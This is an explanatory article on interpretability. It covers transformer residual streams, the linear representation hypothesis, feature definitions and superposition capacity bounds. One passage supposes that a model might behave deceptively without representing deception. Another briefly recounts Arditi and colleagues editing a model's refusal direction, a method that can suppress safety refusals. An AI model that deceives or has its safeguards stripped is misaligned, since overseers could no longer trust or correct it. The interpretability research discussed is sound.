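# Linear feature directions in transformers and whether they are real internal features

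## The residual stream and how layers read and write directions

A linear feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal vector space that tracks some property of the text being processed, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or whether a passage is about the colour green. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for such directions in transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. They measure the model's internal state along a direction to learn what information it holds about a text, and they add or remove the direction to change the output. It is often easy to find a direction that tracks a concept, but harder to show that the model itself uses that direction in its computation. Both the appeal of these directions and the doubts about them start from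 the way a transformer stores its intermediate results.

### A running sum

A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it looks up a list of d numbers called the embedding. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, one with 43 layers and d = 4,096 and the other with 61 layers and d = 7,168.

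In the standard design a block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a new vector from it and adds the two together, so the state after the last layer L is

h_final = embedding + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

where a_1 is the output of the first attention block, m_1 that of the first MLP block, and so on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative, and they saw hints that some parts of trained models do this kind of clearing up.

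### Reading and writing

Researchers say that blocks "read from" and "write to" the stream. Writing is the addition just described, and reading means taking dot products. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results. If a vector u has length 1, u · h is the signed length of h's component along u, also called its projection. A weight matrix is a stack of vectors, so multiplying the state by the matrix takes the dot product of the state with each of them.

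Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out what happens inside an MLP block. Each neuron i has an input vector r_i and an output vector w_i. It takes the dot product r_i · h, passes the number through a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds w_i to the stream in proportion to the result:

MLP(h) = g(r_1 · h) w_1 + g(r_2 · h) w_2 + …

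An attention block consists of several heads, each of which reads a comparatively small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions. A head uses dot products to weight each earlier position, multiplies those positions' vectors by a matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the current position's vector. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) give the example of a copy head, which reads the direction for "word X is present" and writes a different direction that makes the model more likely to output X.

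The unembedding matrix, applied after the last layer, has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final state with each vector gives that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, Ferrando and colleagues can split any token's score into separate contributions from the embedding, every attention head and every MLP block, provided they treat the last normalisation step, explained below, as a fixed scaling.

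Three dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and let the state be

h = 5u + (0, 0, 2) = (3, 4, 2).

Reading the state (3, 4, 2) along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 5. If a layer then adds 2u, the state becomes (4.2, 5.6, 2) and the reading becomes 7. So far everything is linear, because adding two units of u raises the reading by two.

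### Normalisation

Modern transformers, however, normalise the state vector before each block reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to the vector's length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first.

Dividing by the length alone changes the readings in the example. The original h has length √29, about 5.39, so the reading along u is 0.93 instead of 5. After the layer has added 2u, the length is √53, about 7.28, and the reading is 0.96. A 40 per cent rise in the stream becomes a rise of less than 4 per cent at the next block's input. Adding 95u instead of 2u would only bring the reading to 0.9998, and no amount could raise it above 1. The third coordinate falls from 0.37 to 0.27, although the layer did not write to it. The ratio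 between the components is preserved, at 5 to 2 before the addition and 7 to 2 after. A later block therefore receives the strength of u relative to everything else in the stream, on a nonlinear scale.

Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their account, arguing that "up to a variable scaling" it can merge into the neighbouring weights. That is right for any single input, but the scaling varies across inputs, and that variation is the nonlinearity in the example. It may not matter much, at least in small and older models. Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from every model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family, and the prediction loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03.

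The length of the state still matters, even though each block divides it out. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports experiments that moved the internal vectors of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, by equal distances, changing either their direction or their length. With the smallest displacement, a change of direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as a change of length. But changes of length did more damage on a test of grammatical judgement. One plausible reason length matters is that a later block's addition does not grow with the stream, so the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one.

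### Why single coordinates mean little

In the example, u is spread over two coordinates. If we rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis, u becomes (1, 0, 0), h becomes (5, 0, 2), and their dot product is still 5. A whole transformer can be rotated in the same way. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that rotating a vector before or after RMSNorm gives the same result, once the learned factors have been moved into the adjacent matrices. So if we apply one rotation to everything that writes to the stream and build the reverse rotation into everything that reads from it, from the embedding through to the unembedding, the model computes the same function with different numbers in its stream. In theory, then, there is no reason for an individual coordinate, such as the 17th, to stand for anything. Researchers call this having no privileged basis. The neurons inside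 an MLP block do have one, because the function g acts on each neuron separately and a rotation there would change the output.

Trained models treat some coordinates of the residual stream as special, which the theory does not predict. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a state should roughly follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the coordinate system. They also rotated the trained weights themselves, in a version of the model whose normalisation is unaffected by rotation, and the loss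 hardly changed. The model therefore works about as well without its special coordinates, so something in training must favour them. After finding evidence against LayerNorm and rounding errors as the cause, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. It is less clear how far this result applies to the newest models, since DeepSeek, for one, now trains most of its weights with a different algorithm, Muon.

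Coordinates do not carry over from one model to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of the small model Pythia-70m and finds that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. A set of directions that reconstructs one copy's states well fails completely on another's, and a single rotation repairs most of the failure. A feature direction in one trained network may therefore have a counterpart in another, but its coordinates will be different.

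### Whether the running sum makes the stream linear

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", and people often cite this as a reason to trust methods that work with directions. John Hewitt, a computer scientist, disputes this inference in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He argues that anyone who calls the residual stream linear needs to say what it is linear with respect to.

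The residual stream is the sum of the earlier blocks' outputs, so it is trivially linear in them. But adding a vector v at layer 10 does not change the state at layer 20 by v, or by any simple function of v. The state is still a sum, but the outputs of blocks 11 to 20 change too, because those blocks receive altered inputs and process them through the MLP's nonlinear function, normalisation and attention to other positions.

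In the three-dimensional example, a single later neuron with a threshold is enough to make an intervention's effect disproportionate to its size. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the neuron writes nothing when the reading along u is 6 or less, and writes in proportion to the excess when the reading is above 6. The reading starts at 5. Adding u raises it to 6, so the neuron still writes nothing. Adding 2u raises it to 7, and the neuron starts to write.

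Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its state is also a weighted sum of the earlier outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the others. If deep linearity means only this, every neural network has it.

This last step seems a little hasty. With residual connections, v does arrive at layer 20, along with any changes the intervening blocks have made, whereas without them nothing guarantees that it arrives. Hewitt partly concedes this when he says that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions on which additive interventions work. He also rejects the reply that each block at least reads and writes linearly. He says that beginning with a linear step does not make a function any more linear, and that a linear read guarantees only that the block ignores directions its matrix does not cover, which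 is an empty guarantee for an MLP whose matrix covers every direction. He is right about MLPs, but an attention head that reads 128 dimensions out of several thousand does ignore most directions, so the guarantee has some content there. His case against linear writes also relies on a normalisation step at the block's output, while most current models normalise at the input. The inference he is attacking still fails, because knowing that a neuron adds a fixed vector is not enough to know what the next ten layers will do with it.

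Experiments support him, though not uniformly. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* reports tests on GPT-2 Large with pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. The experimenters moved an early activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. For some pairs the output changed at a fairly steady rate, but for others it barely changed, then switched abruptly, then barely changed again. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed these plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in the version of the model from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm, so normalisation does not seem to be necessary.

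Hewitt does allow one exception, which is that the scores for the next word are linear in the last state, because only the unembedding remains. The logit lens extends this to earlier layers by applying the unembedding to a state from the middle of the network to see which words it favours. The problem is that this assumes the middle layers and the last layer use the same coordinates. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds that the logit lens gives uninterpretable results in earlier layers, and replaces it with a lens that estimates, averaged over a thousand prompts, how a small change at a given layer alters the final state. This lens still gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network, but it measures how changes affect the final state instead of assuming it. That is close to what Hewitt asks for, since he doesn't object to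 adding vectors to the stream as long as the method is justified by its results and not by the architecture.

Some newer architectures change the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams per position, and each layer mixes them with weights that depend on the input. The total of the four still grows as a running sum, but the blocks read a weighted mixture instead of the total. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another design, in which each block receives a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. They trained a four-stream model, erased two streams at a time and then restored one of the pair. Restoring that stream repaired on average between 58 and 84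 per cent of the damage, depending on the pair, so much of the information seems to be in more than one stream.

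## What it means for a feature to be represented linearly

Researchers found meaningful directions before transformers existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that adding and subtracting the word vectors a language model had learned roughly tracked the words' meanings. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman", for example, gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" looked like a gender direction that could be added to any word. The pattern did not always hold. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but less than 30 per cent in a larger one, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

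The modern version of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. Its short form is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, where activations are the values a network's internal vectors take on a particular input. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The short form doesn't define a feature or specify what "linear" requires beyond a direction. People have filled these gaps so differently that two papers can both report support for the hypothesis after testing different things.

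### What counts as a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that made the term popular, and commit firmly to none. A fourth definition comes from thinking of the network as a program. Two test cases help distinguish the four. One is the pair "dog" and "greyhound". The other is a hypothetical loop counter, a number in the residual stream that records how many times successive layers have repeated the same step.

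The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use it for their mathematics in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, where a feature assigns a number to every text and exists whether or not any model computes it. Under this definition, "dog" and "greyhound" are both features, and so is the loop counter, because the input determines every number inside the network. Arbitrary combinations such as "greyhound or Tuesday" also count. Elhage and colleagues think this definition misses something, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features while cat + car seems to be a mixture of two features.

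One could instead require that people recognise the property as a concept. This definition includes dogs and greyhounds but excludes the loop counter, since someone reading the texts on which the counter is high might find nothing they have in common. Elhage and colleagues worry that it excludes too much. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, that structure should count as a feature. The definition also doesn't settle whether a given network has separate directions for dogs and greyhounds, or represents a greyhound as a combination of "dog", "thin" and "fast".

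If we think of the network as a program, a feature is an intermediate variable, like a loop counter, that the network computes on the way to its output and uses in later steps. "Dog" is a feature if later layers use it, for instance to raise the score of "barked", but not if they use only the individual breeds, even though an observer could add up the breeds to get a good measure of "dog". A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, makes a similar point with coloured shapes. It says that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can predict "red" from a code that doesn't seem to have a red feature. If a network had one direction for red squares, another for red circles and so on, the sum of the red ones would track redness even if no part of the network used that sum.

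*Toy Models* uses another definition: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify, because vision models above a certain size keep developing them. Humans no longer need to understand the feature, and "greyhound or Tuesday" is presumably excluded. *Toy Models* concedes that the definition is slightly circular and gives little help with features that have only been seen sharing neurons with others, which is the more common case. The test cases also show that a very large network can be a poor guide to the features of a smaller one. A very large network may well have a neuron for greyhounds, but the smaller network we are studying may or may not have a direction for them. A very large network might also carry out the repeated steps in parallel and never need a counter, and then the definition would not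 count the counter as a feature even of the smaller network that uses it.

The intermediate-variable definition is the relevant one for deciding whether a direction belongs to the model's own computation. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires already knowing something about that computation. Most experiments therefore start from a human concept and try to show that the model uses it as an intermediate variable.

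Whether a representation is linear can depend on which feature is chosen. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small GPT model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece, with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the probes had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers was 99 per cent. The two descriptions are equivalent if one knows whose turn it is. But because the players alternate, a black piece is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single direction for "black" could work on both.

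### Addition and scaling

*Toy Models* calls a representation linear if every feature i has a direction W_i and the activation is

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …

where x_i is the strength of feature i on this input. Only this last step has to be linear. Working out x_i from the text, for example how sarcastic a sentence is, may take many nonlinear layers.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later called this definition confusing. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, he wrote that it conflates the claim that each feature is one-dimensional, a single number multiplying a single vector, with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which describes features that seem to need two dimensions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Olah now uses "linear representation"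 only for the mathematical claim, which has two parts. When several features are present, their vectors add up (composition as addition), and a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector pointing the same way (intensity as scaling).

If a network composes features by adding their vectors, it can't assign an unrelated vector to each combination of features. For example, if colour and shape add, changing a red square to a green square must shift the representation by the same vector as changing a red circle to a green circle. If the two shifts are unrelated, the network may still encode all the information about colour and shape, but it doesn't combine them by adding.

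Addition also limits what a fixed set of features can express. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so adding the vectors for "duck", "capybara" and "on top of" gives the same result whichever animal is on top. To tell the two scenes apart, a network needs something more, perhaps separate directions for "duck above" and "duck below". If those directions are counted as features, the representation is additive again, so a failure of addition may only mean that the observer started with the wrong features.

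When a feature is represented linearly, a change in its intensity scales a vector along a fixed direction. A network that represents mild annoyance along one direction and fury along an unrelated one doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a network that uses a vector's length to record which thing is present instead of how much of it there is, as some small recurrent networks do with a token's position in a sequence.

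"Intensity" doesn't describe some features well, though. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish features that code for presence ("this token is the word cat") from features that code for a value, such as a coordinate. They trained a small network to judge the direction from one American city to another, and a linear probe then predicted the coordinates of held-out cities almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the directions that carried the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed just those directions, so the network does use them. Doubling the component along the longitude direction changes the city's represented location rather than making its longitude stronger. The formula still holds, provided x_i can be any number and not only a degree of presence.

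Neither addition nor scaling requires a feature to be one-dimensional. In a linear feature with several dimensions, each value, such as Tuesday, has its own ray from the origin. Moving out along the ray increases the intensity, and turning to another ray changes the meaning. Olah thinks the distinction matters because most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features need a plane, but if addition and scaling fail, "it's back to the drawing board", since it is no longer clear how to think about a network's weights.

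### Whether a feature must also be readable

Olah considered a third criterion, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, and left it open. An example from an appendix to *Toy Models* shows why one might want it. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into a single number t, which amounts to keeping the first decimal place of x and writing y after it. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.72, t is 0.372. They offer this as an example of nonlinear compression. Yet if x only ever takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then

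t = x + y/10,

which is a sum of two features, each scaling as it should. It passes both of Olah's tests. What fails is reading y back out. One has to throw away the first decimal place, and no linear function of t can do that.

*Toy Models* treats readability as a benefit of linear representation, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with one dot product. Garg and colleagues show that linear readability is a separate and stronger requirement. If features must be read linearly, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, rather than in proportion to it.

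"Readable" can have a strict or a lax meaning. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features whose positive and negative cases can be separated by a flat boundary (the lax meaning) from features whose value a linear function returns to within a small error on every input (the strict one). Features that are readable only in the lax sense can be hard to use in later computation. Suppose texts with two properties give readings of (1, 1) or (10, 10), while texts with only one of them give (10, −1) or (−1, 10). A threshold at zero classifies each property perfectly. But no straight line separates the texts that have both properties from the texts that have one, because the midpoint of (10, −1) and (−1, 10) is (4.5, 4.5), which lies between (1, 1) and (10, 10). If the readings were always close to 0 or 1, a later neuron could detect texts with both properties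 by adding the readings and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5.

Olah hesitated because he wasn't sure how to formalise readability, or whether it belongs in the definition of a linear representation. When features are one-dimensional and well separated, readability follows from the other two properties, so adding it would change nothing. In the packing example, the features are not separated, since both lie on the same line. A continuous feature such as a circle of hues is a harder case, because neighbouring points are almost parallel by construction and the network may still have to distinguish them.

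### Some features, all features and readable meanings

Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction that Lewis Smith drew in 2024. The strong hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and the weak hypothesis is that they represent some of them that way. Either hypothesis often comes with a further assumption that each direction is monosemantic, which means it has a single meaning a person could state, such as "Arabic text".

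Whether the strong hypothesis is true of a network is a separate question from whether the network's directions are easy to interpret. Suppose a network keeps every variable on its own direction, including a loop counter and other bookkeeping variables. The strong hypothesis is true of this network, but nobody would find the counter's meaning by looking at the texts where its value is high, because it only makes sense to someone who knows which procedure is doing the counting. Now suppose another network has clear, nameable directions for French and for the Golden Gate Bridge but stores the days of the week in a circle. The weak hypothesis is true of this network, and every direction anyone has found has one meaning, but the strong hypothesis is false as stated because no single direction holds the day. Someone who accepts Olah's definition could still say that all of this network's features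 are linear. Counterexamples like this refute the claim that features are one-dimensional, but they may be consistent with addition and scaling.

Different projects need different ones of these assumptions. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and so be able to say that "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature". That would require something close to both the strong hypothesis and the single-meaning assumption. Even then, a model might behave deceptively without representing deception, just as a person can follow grammatical rules they can't state. Changing a model's behaviour by adding one well-tested direction requires only that the weak hypothesis hold for that one feature.

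### Subspace, measurement and intervention

In his 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and said that he soon went from asking whether it was true to asking what it meant. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found three meanings of the hypothesis in the literature.

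- Subspace: the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can predict the value of the concept, for example whether the next word will be English or French.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept, for example from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

These need not go together. To connect them, Park and colleagues define a concept as something one can vary in isolation. Gender and language can vary independently, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because one can't translate a word into both languages at once.

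The link from subspace to measurement takes only a line of algebra. Let h be the model's final state and γ(y) the unembedding vector of the word y. Because the softmax function turns dot products into probabilities,

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · γ(queen) − h · γ(king) = h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences for all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector v, then h · v measures the concept for every pair, up to a scale that varies by pair. To intervene on the concept, we add a vector s to h. This shifts the log-odds for each pair in proportion to s · v, so s must have a positive dot product with v. It must also have a dot product of zero with the corresponding vector for every concept that can vary independently of this one. The vectors s and v generally differ, although Park and colleagues construct a special inner product under which they coincide.

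They found such directions in the last layer of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for concepts including gender, language and plurals, but not for the relation of part to whole. Their theorems cover less than people often cite them for. Lee and colleagues point out that the algebra works only for the final state, after which only the unembedding remains, while experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The approach also needs pairs of words that differ in just one respect, and a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite to form such a pair. Veitch also says the concepts "don't need to have an ontological status for the model". They are things people can vary in the text, so a theorem about them does not by itself identify a variable that the model computes.

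Outside that special case, a feature can satisfy one version of linearity without satisfying the others. *Beyond Decodability* reports that a linear decoder can often recover features from vision models trained from scratch even when the models lack additive structure, and that these models then fail on new combinations of familiar parts. Additive structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) likewise treats separability, consistent directions and addition as different properties.

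Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", and they show how easily one study can switch between versions of it. Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a single vector for a model's tendency to refuse requests and used it to edit activations in two ways. They added the vector to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its orientation matters. Both edits worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both edits but object to leaving unstated that the two edits rest on different assumptions about what the vector is.

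### Claims that can turn out false

Lee and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the weak hypothesis cannot be refuted. A single feature that isn't a direction would refute the strong hypothesis, but the weak one is only that some features are directions. Evidence for the weak hypothesis is also hard to generalize. Finding a gender direction with "king" and "queen" is little evidence that gender bias in sentences about nurses is also a direction, even though both are called gender, and a result about one model may not hold for another.

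They propose tying every claim to a model M, a layer l, a feature f and a distribution of inputs D, and stating whether the claim is about formation or use. Formation means that the feature can be read linearly from the activation h, so that for some matrix W and offset b, Wh + b predicts the feature on inputs from D with an average error below a stated tolerance. Use means that the model relies on this representation, so that editing the activation to change the feature changes the output as a change in the feature itself would. The Othello probes are evidence of formation, while steering experiments are attempts to show use. The claim should specify the inputs because the result can depend on them, as GloVe's score depended on which analogies people tried.

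This is an improvement because it is now clear what result would count against a claim. But formation in this sense is much weaker than linearity in Olah's. It requires only a successful linear readout, so the code with separate directions for red squares and red circles would count as representing "red", whether or not its colours and shapes add. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the survey's own list of counterexamples. Lee and colleagues classify the circle of weekdays as a non-linear representation, but their definition allows a feature to have several coordinates, so the circle meets it if a linear map can recover a day's two coordinates.

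No counterexample can refute the weak hypothesis that some features are directions, so it is unfalsifiable, but one good example can establish it. Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge. So the weak hypothesis, read literally, is true and not very interesting. Lee and colleagues have a stronger objection when they criticize people for citing it as a reason to expect that some other feature, in some other layer, will be linear too. The existence of some linear features doesn't show that another feature is linear.

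Linearity is easier to defend as a working assumption. A researcher who assumes that a feature is linear can train a probe and test it on new inputs, or add a vector and watch the output, and either attempt can fail. As Lee and colleagues accept, findings made this way remain valid observations about the model studied even if the assumption proves false elsewhere. The risk is that if nobody tries a nonlinear method on the same feature, researchers may mistake a modest linear result for a full account of it.

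There is a little evidence about when to expect the assumption to hold. In work the survey describes, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map from subject to object tends to capture relations whose subject and object often appear together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, and tends to fail for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. It is still unknown whether frequency causes the difference, and whether it matters for features that are not relations between two names.

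## How many features can share the stream, and why they might be linear

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a model could track at most 4,096 properties of a text at each position, which seems too few for all the people, places, languages and topics that models can write about. The superposition hypothesis is that networks get round this limit by using almost perpendicular directions, of which there are far more. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word vectors in 2016 and 2018.

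### Almost perpendicular directions

Superposition relies on randomly chosen directions in high-dimensional space being nearly perpendicular, and on most features of text being sparse, meaning that they are rarely active. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. Features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for Arabic, for example, are sparse because most tokens have nothing to do with either.

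Suppose each feature has a direction W_i of length 1 and the state is the sum of the active features' vectors. Taking the dot product with W_i then gives

W_i · h = x_i + (the sum of x_j (W_i · W_j) over the other active features j).

The term in brackets is called interference. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, each adds or subtracts about 0.016. Because the signs are random, these contributions mostly cancel, and their typical total is √20/64, or about 0.07. A feature that is present reads about 1 and an absent one about 0, each give or take 0.07. A threshold at 0.5 separates them easily. The number of features active at once matters much more than the number stored. With 20 active, even if the stream has directions for a million features, the chance that any reading falls on the wrong side of 0.5 is less than one in a million. With 1,000 active, the typical interference rises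 to 0.49 and the threshold is nearly useless.

These figures assume random directions and unrelated features. Real features occur together in groups. For example, a passage about Paris is also likely to be about France and cities. If a trained model gives related features overlapping directions, their interference may not cancel out.

### The toy-model experiment

Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. They generated artificial inputs, each a list of 20 feature values. Each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the 20 values into 5 dimensions and then rebuild them:

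h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss weighted errors on feature i by 0.7^i, so the first few features mattered most. Elhage and colleagues trained this network at several levels of sparsity and compared it with a version without the ReLU.

When the features were always active, the network gave each of the five most important ones its own direction, perpendicular to the other four, and ignored the remaining fifteen. The version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. As sparsity rose, the ReLU network stored extra features, starting with the less important ones. It first arranged them in antipodal pairs, in which two features have opposite vectors. At high sparsity, every feature shared space with others. A smaller version with five features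 and two dimensions showed the same progression. It stored two features at right angles when they were always active, four features in two opposite pairs at 80 per cent sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90 per cent.

Two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, called an antipodal pair, show why sparsity and the ReLU both matter. If only the first is active, with value 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both answers are right. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. At 90 per cent sparsity, exactly one is active on 18 per cent of inputs and both are active on only 1 per cent, so sharing the dimension helps more often than it hurts. Without the ReLU, the −0.8 would remain as an error whenever the first feature was active alone, and storing the second feature would not be worthwhile. A negative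 offset b can also remove small positive interference, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this also shrinks the genuine values.

The change from one arrangement to another can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues took a case with two features and one dimension, and varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The best solution jumped between ignoring the second feature, giving it the whole dimension, and having both features share the dimension.

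Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of this network because they had chosen its features. Nobody has a ground-truth list of features for a language model. The experiment shows that ordinary training produces superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results apply to real networks.

If real models use superposition, both their activations and their weights are harder to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the problem with weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When feature directions overlap, the weights can seem to connect two features even though the connection is only a side effect of packing many features into the same space. Olah and his coauthors consider this a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to how it handled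 one example.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features linearly when at most k of them are active at once. The answer depends on how a later step reads the features. Leaving out constants, some of which depend on the error allowed,

- if any method of reading is allowed, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough;
- if each reading must be a dot product, the layer needs at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and k² log m are enough.

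In both cases, the total number of features m appears only inside a logarithm, so it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, an older branch of mathematics. A nonlinear method can search all the features jointly for a small set whose vectors add up to h. If "Paris" and "rain" account for the whole state, it can ignore the thousands of other directions that overlap with those two. A dot product uses the same vector on every input, so it can't adjust to which other features are active. To keep its error below ε even when all k interference terms have the same sign, it is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. Keeping overlaps below a limit μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives about (k² log m)/ε² dimensions.

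Choosing the directions more cleverly cannot reduce the required d by much. Garg and colleagues prove that if d is too small, at least one feature has k others that all push its reading the same way. An input with only those k features would make the absent feature appear present. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the dot product doesn't avoid the problem, so a single neuron in the next layer faces essentially the same limit as a linear probe.

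The bound for linear reading is so high because it covers every possible input. In the example with a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 20 randomly chosen features produced interference of about 0.07. The 20 features that overlap most with a given direction would together produce about 1.4, more than the feature itself. Ruling this out by the method above would take about 90,000 dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, doesn't require reading to work on every input. For a given set of active features, about k log m dimensions are enough for linear reading with high probability. This weaker requirement is probably closer to what training rewards, since training minimises average error. The stricter bound matters more for inputs designed to fool a probe.

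Storing a feature is also easier than computing with it. Garg and colleagues note that a next layer with a fixed number of neurons computes only that many dot products, so it cannot pick out exponentially many features one by one. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews hand-built networks that compute logical functions of features in superposition. A construction by Hänni and colleagues handles circuits about d^1.5 features wide, and one by Adler and Shavit, which applies a threshold after each stage, comes close to d². For d = 4,096, these widths are about 260,000 and 17 million features, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both far exceed d but are far below the exponential limits on storage.

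### Why features might be linear at all

The capacity results assume that features are stored linearly. Elhage and colleagues gave some informal reasons to expect this. A neuron that matches a template responds more strongly when the match is better, which naturally represents intensity as length, and most of a network's arithmetic is linear. Later researchers have looked for a more precise cause in the training objective, the architecture or the data.

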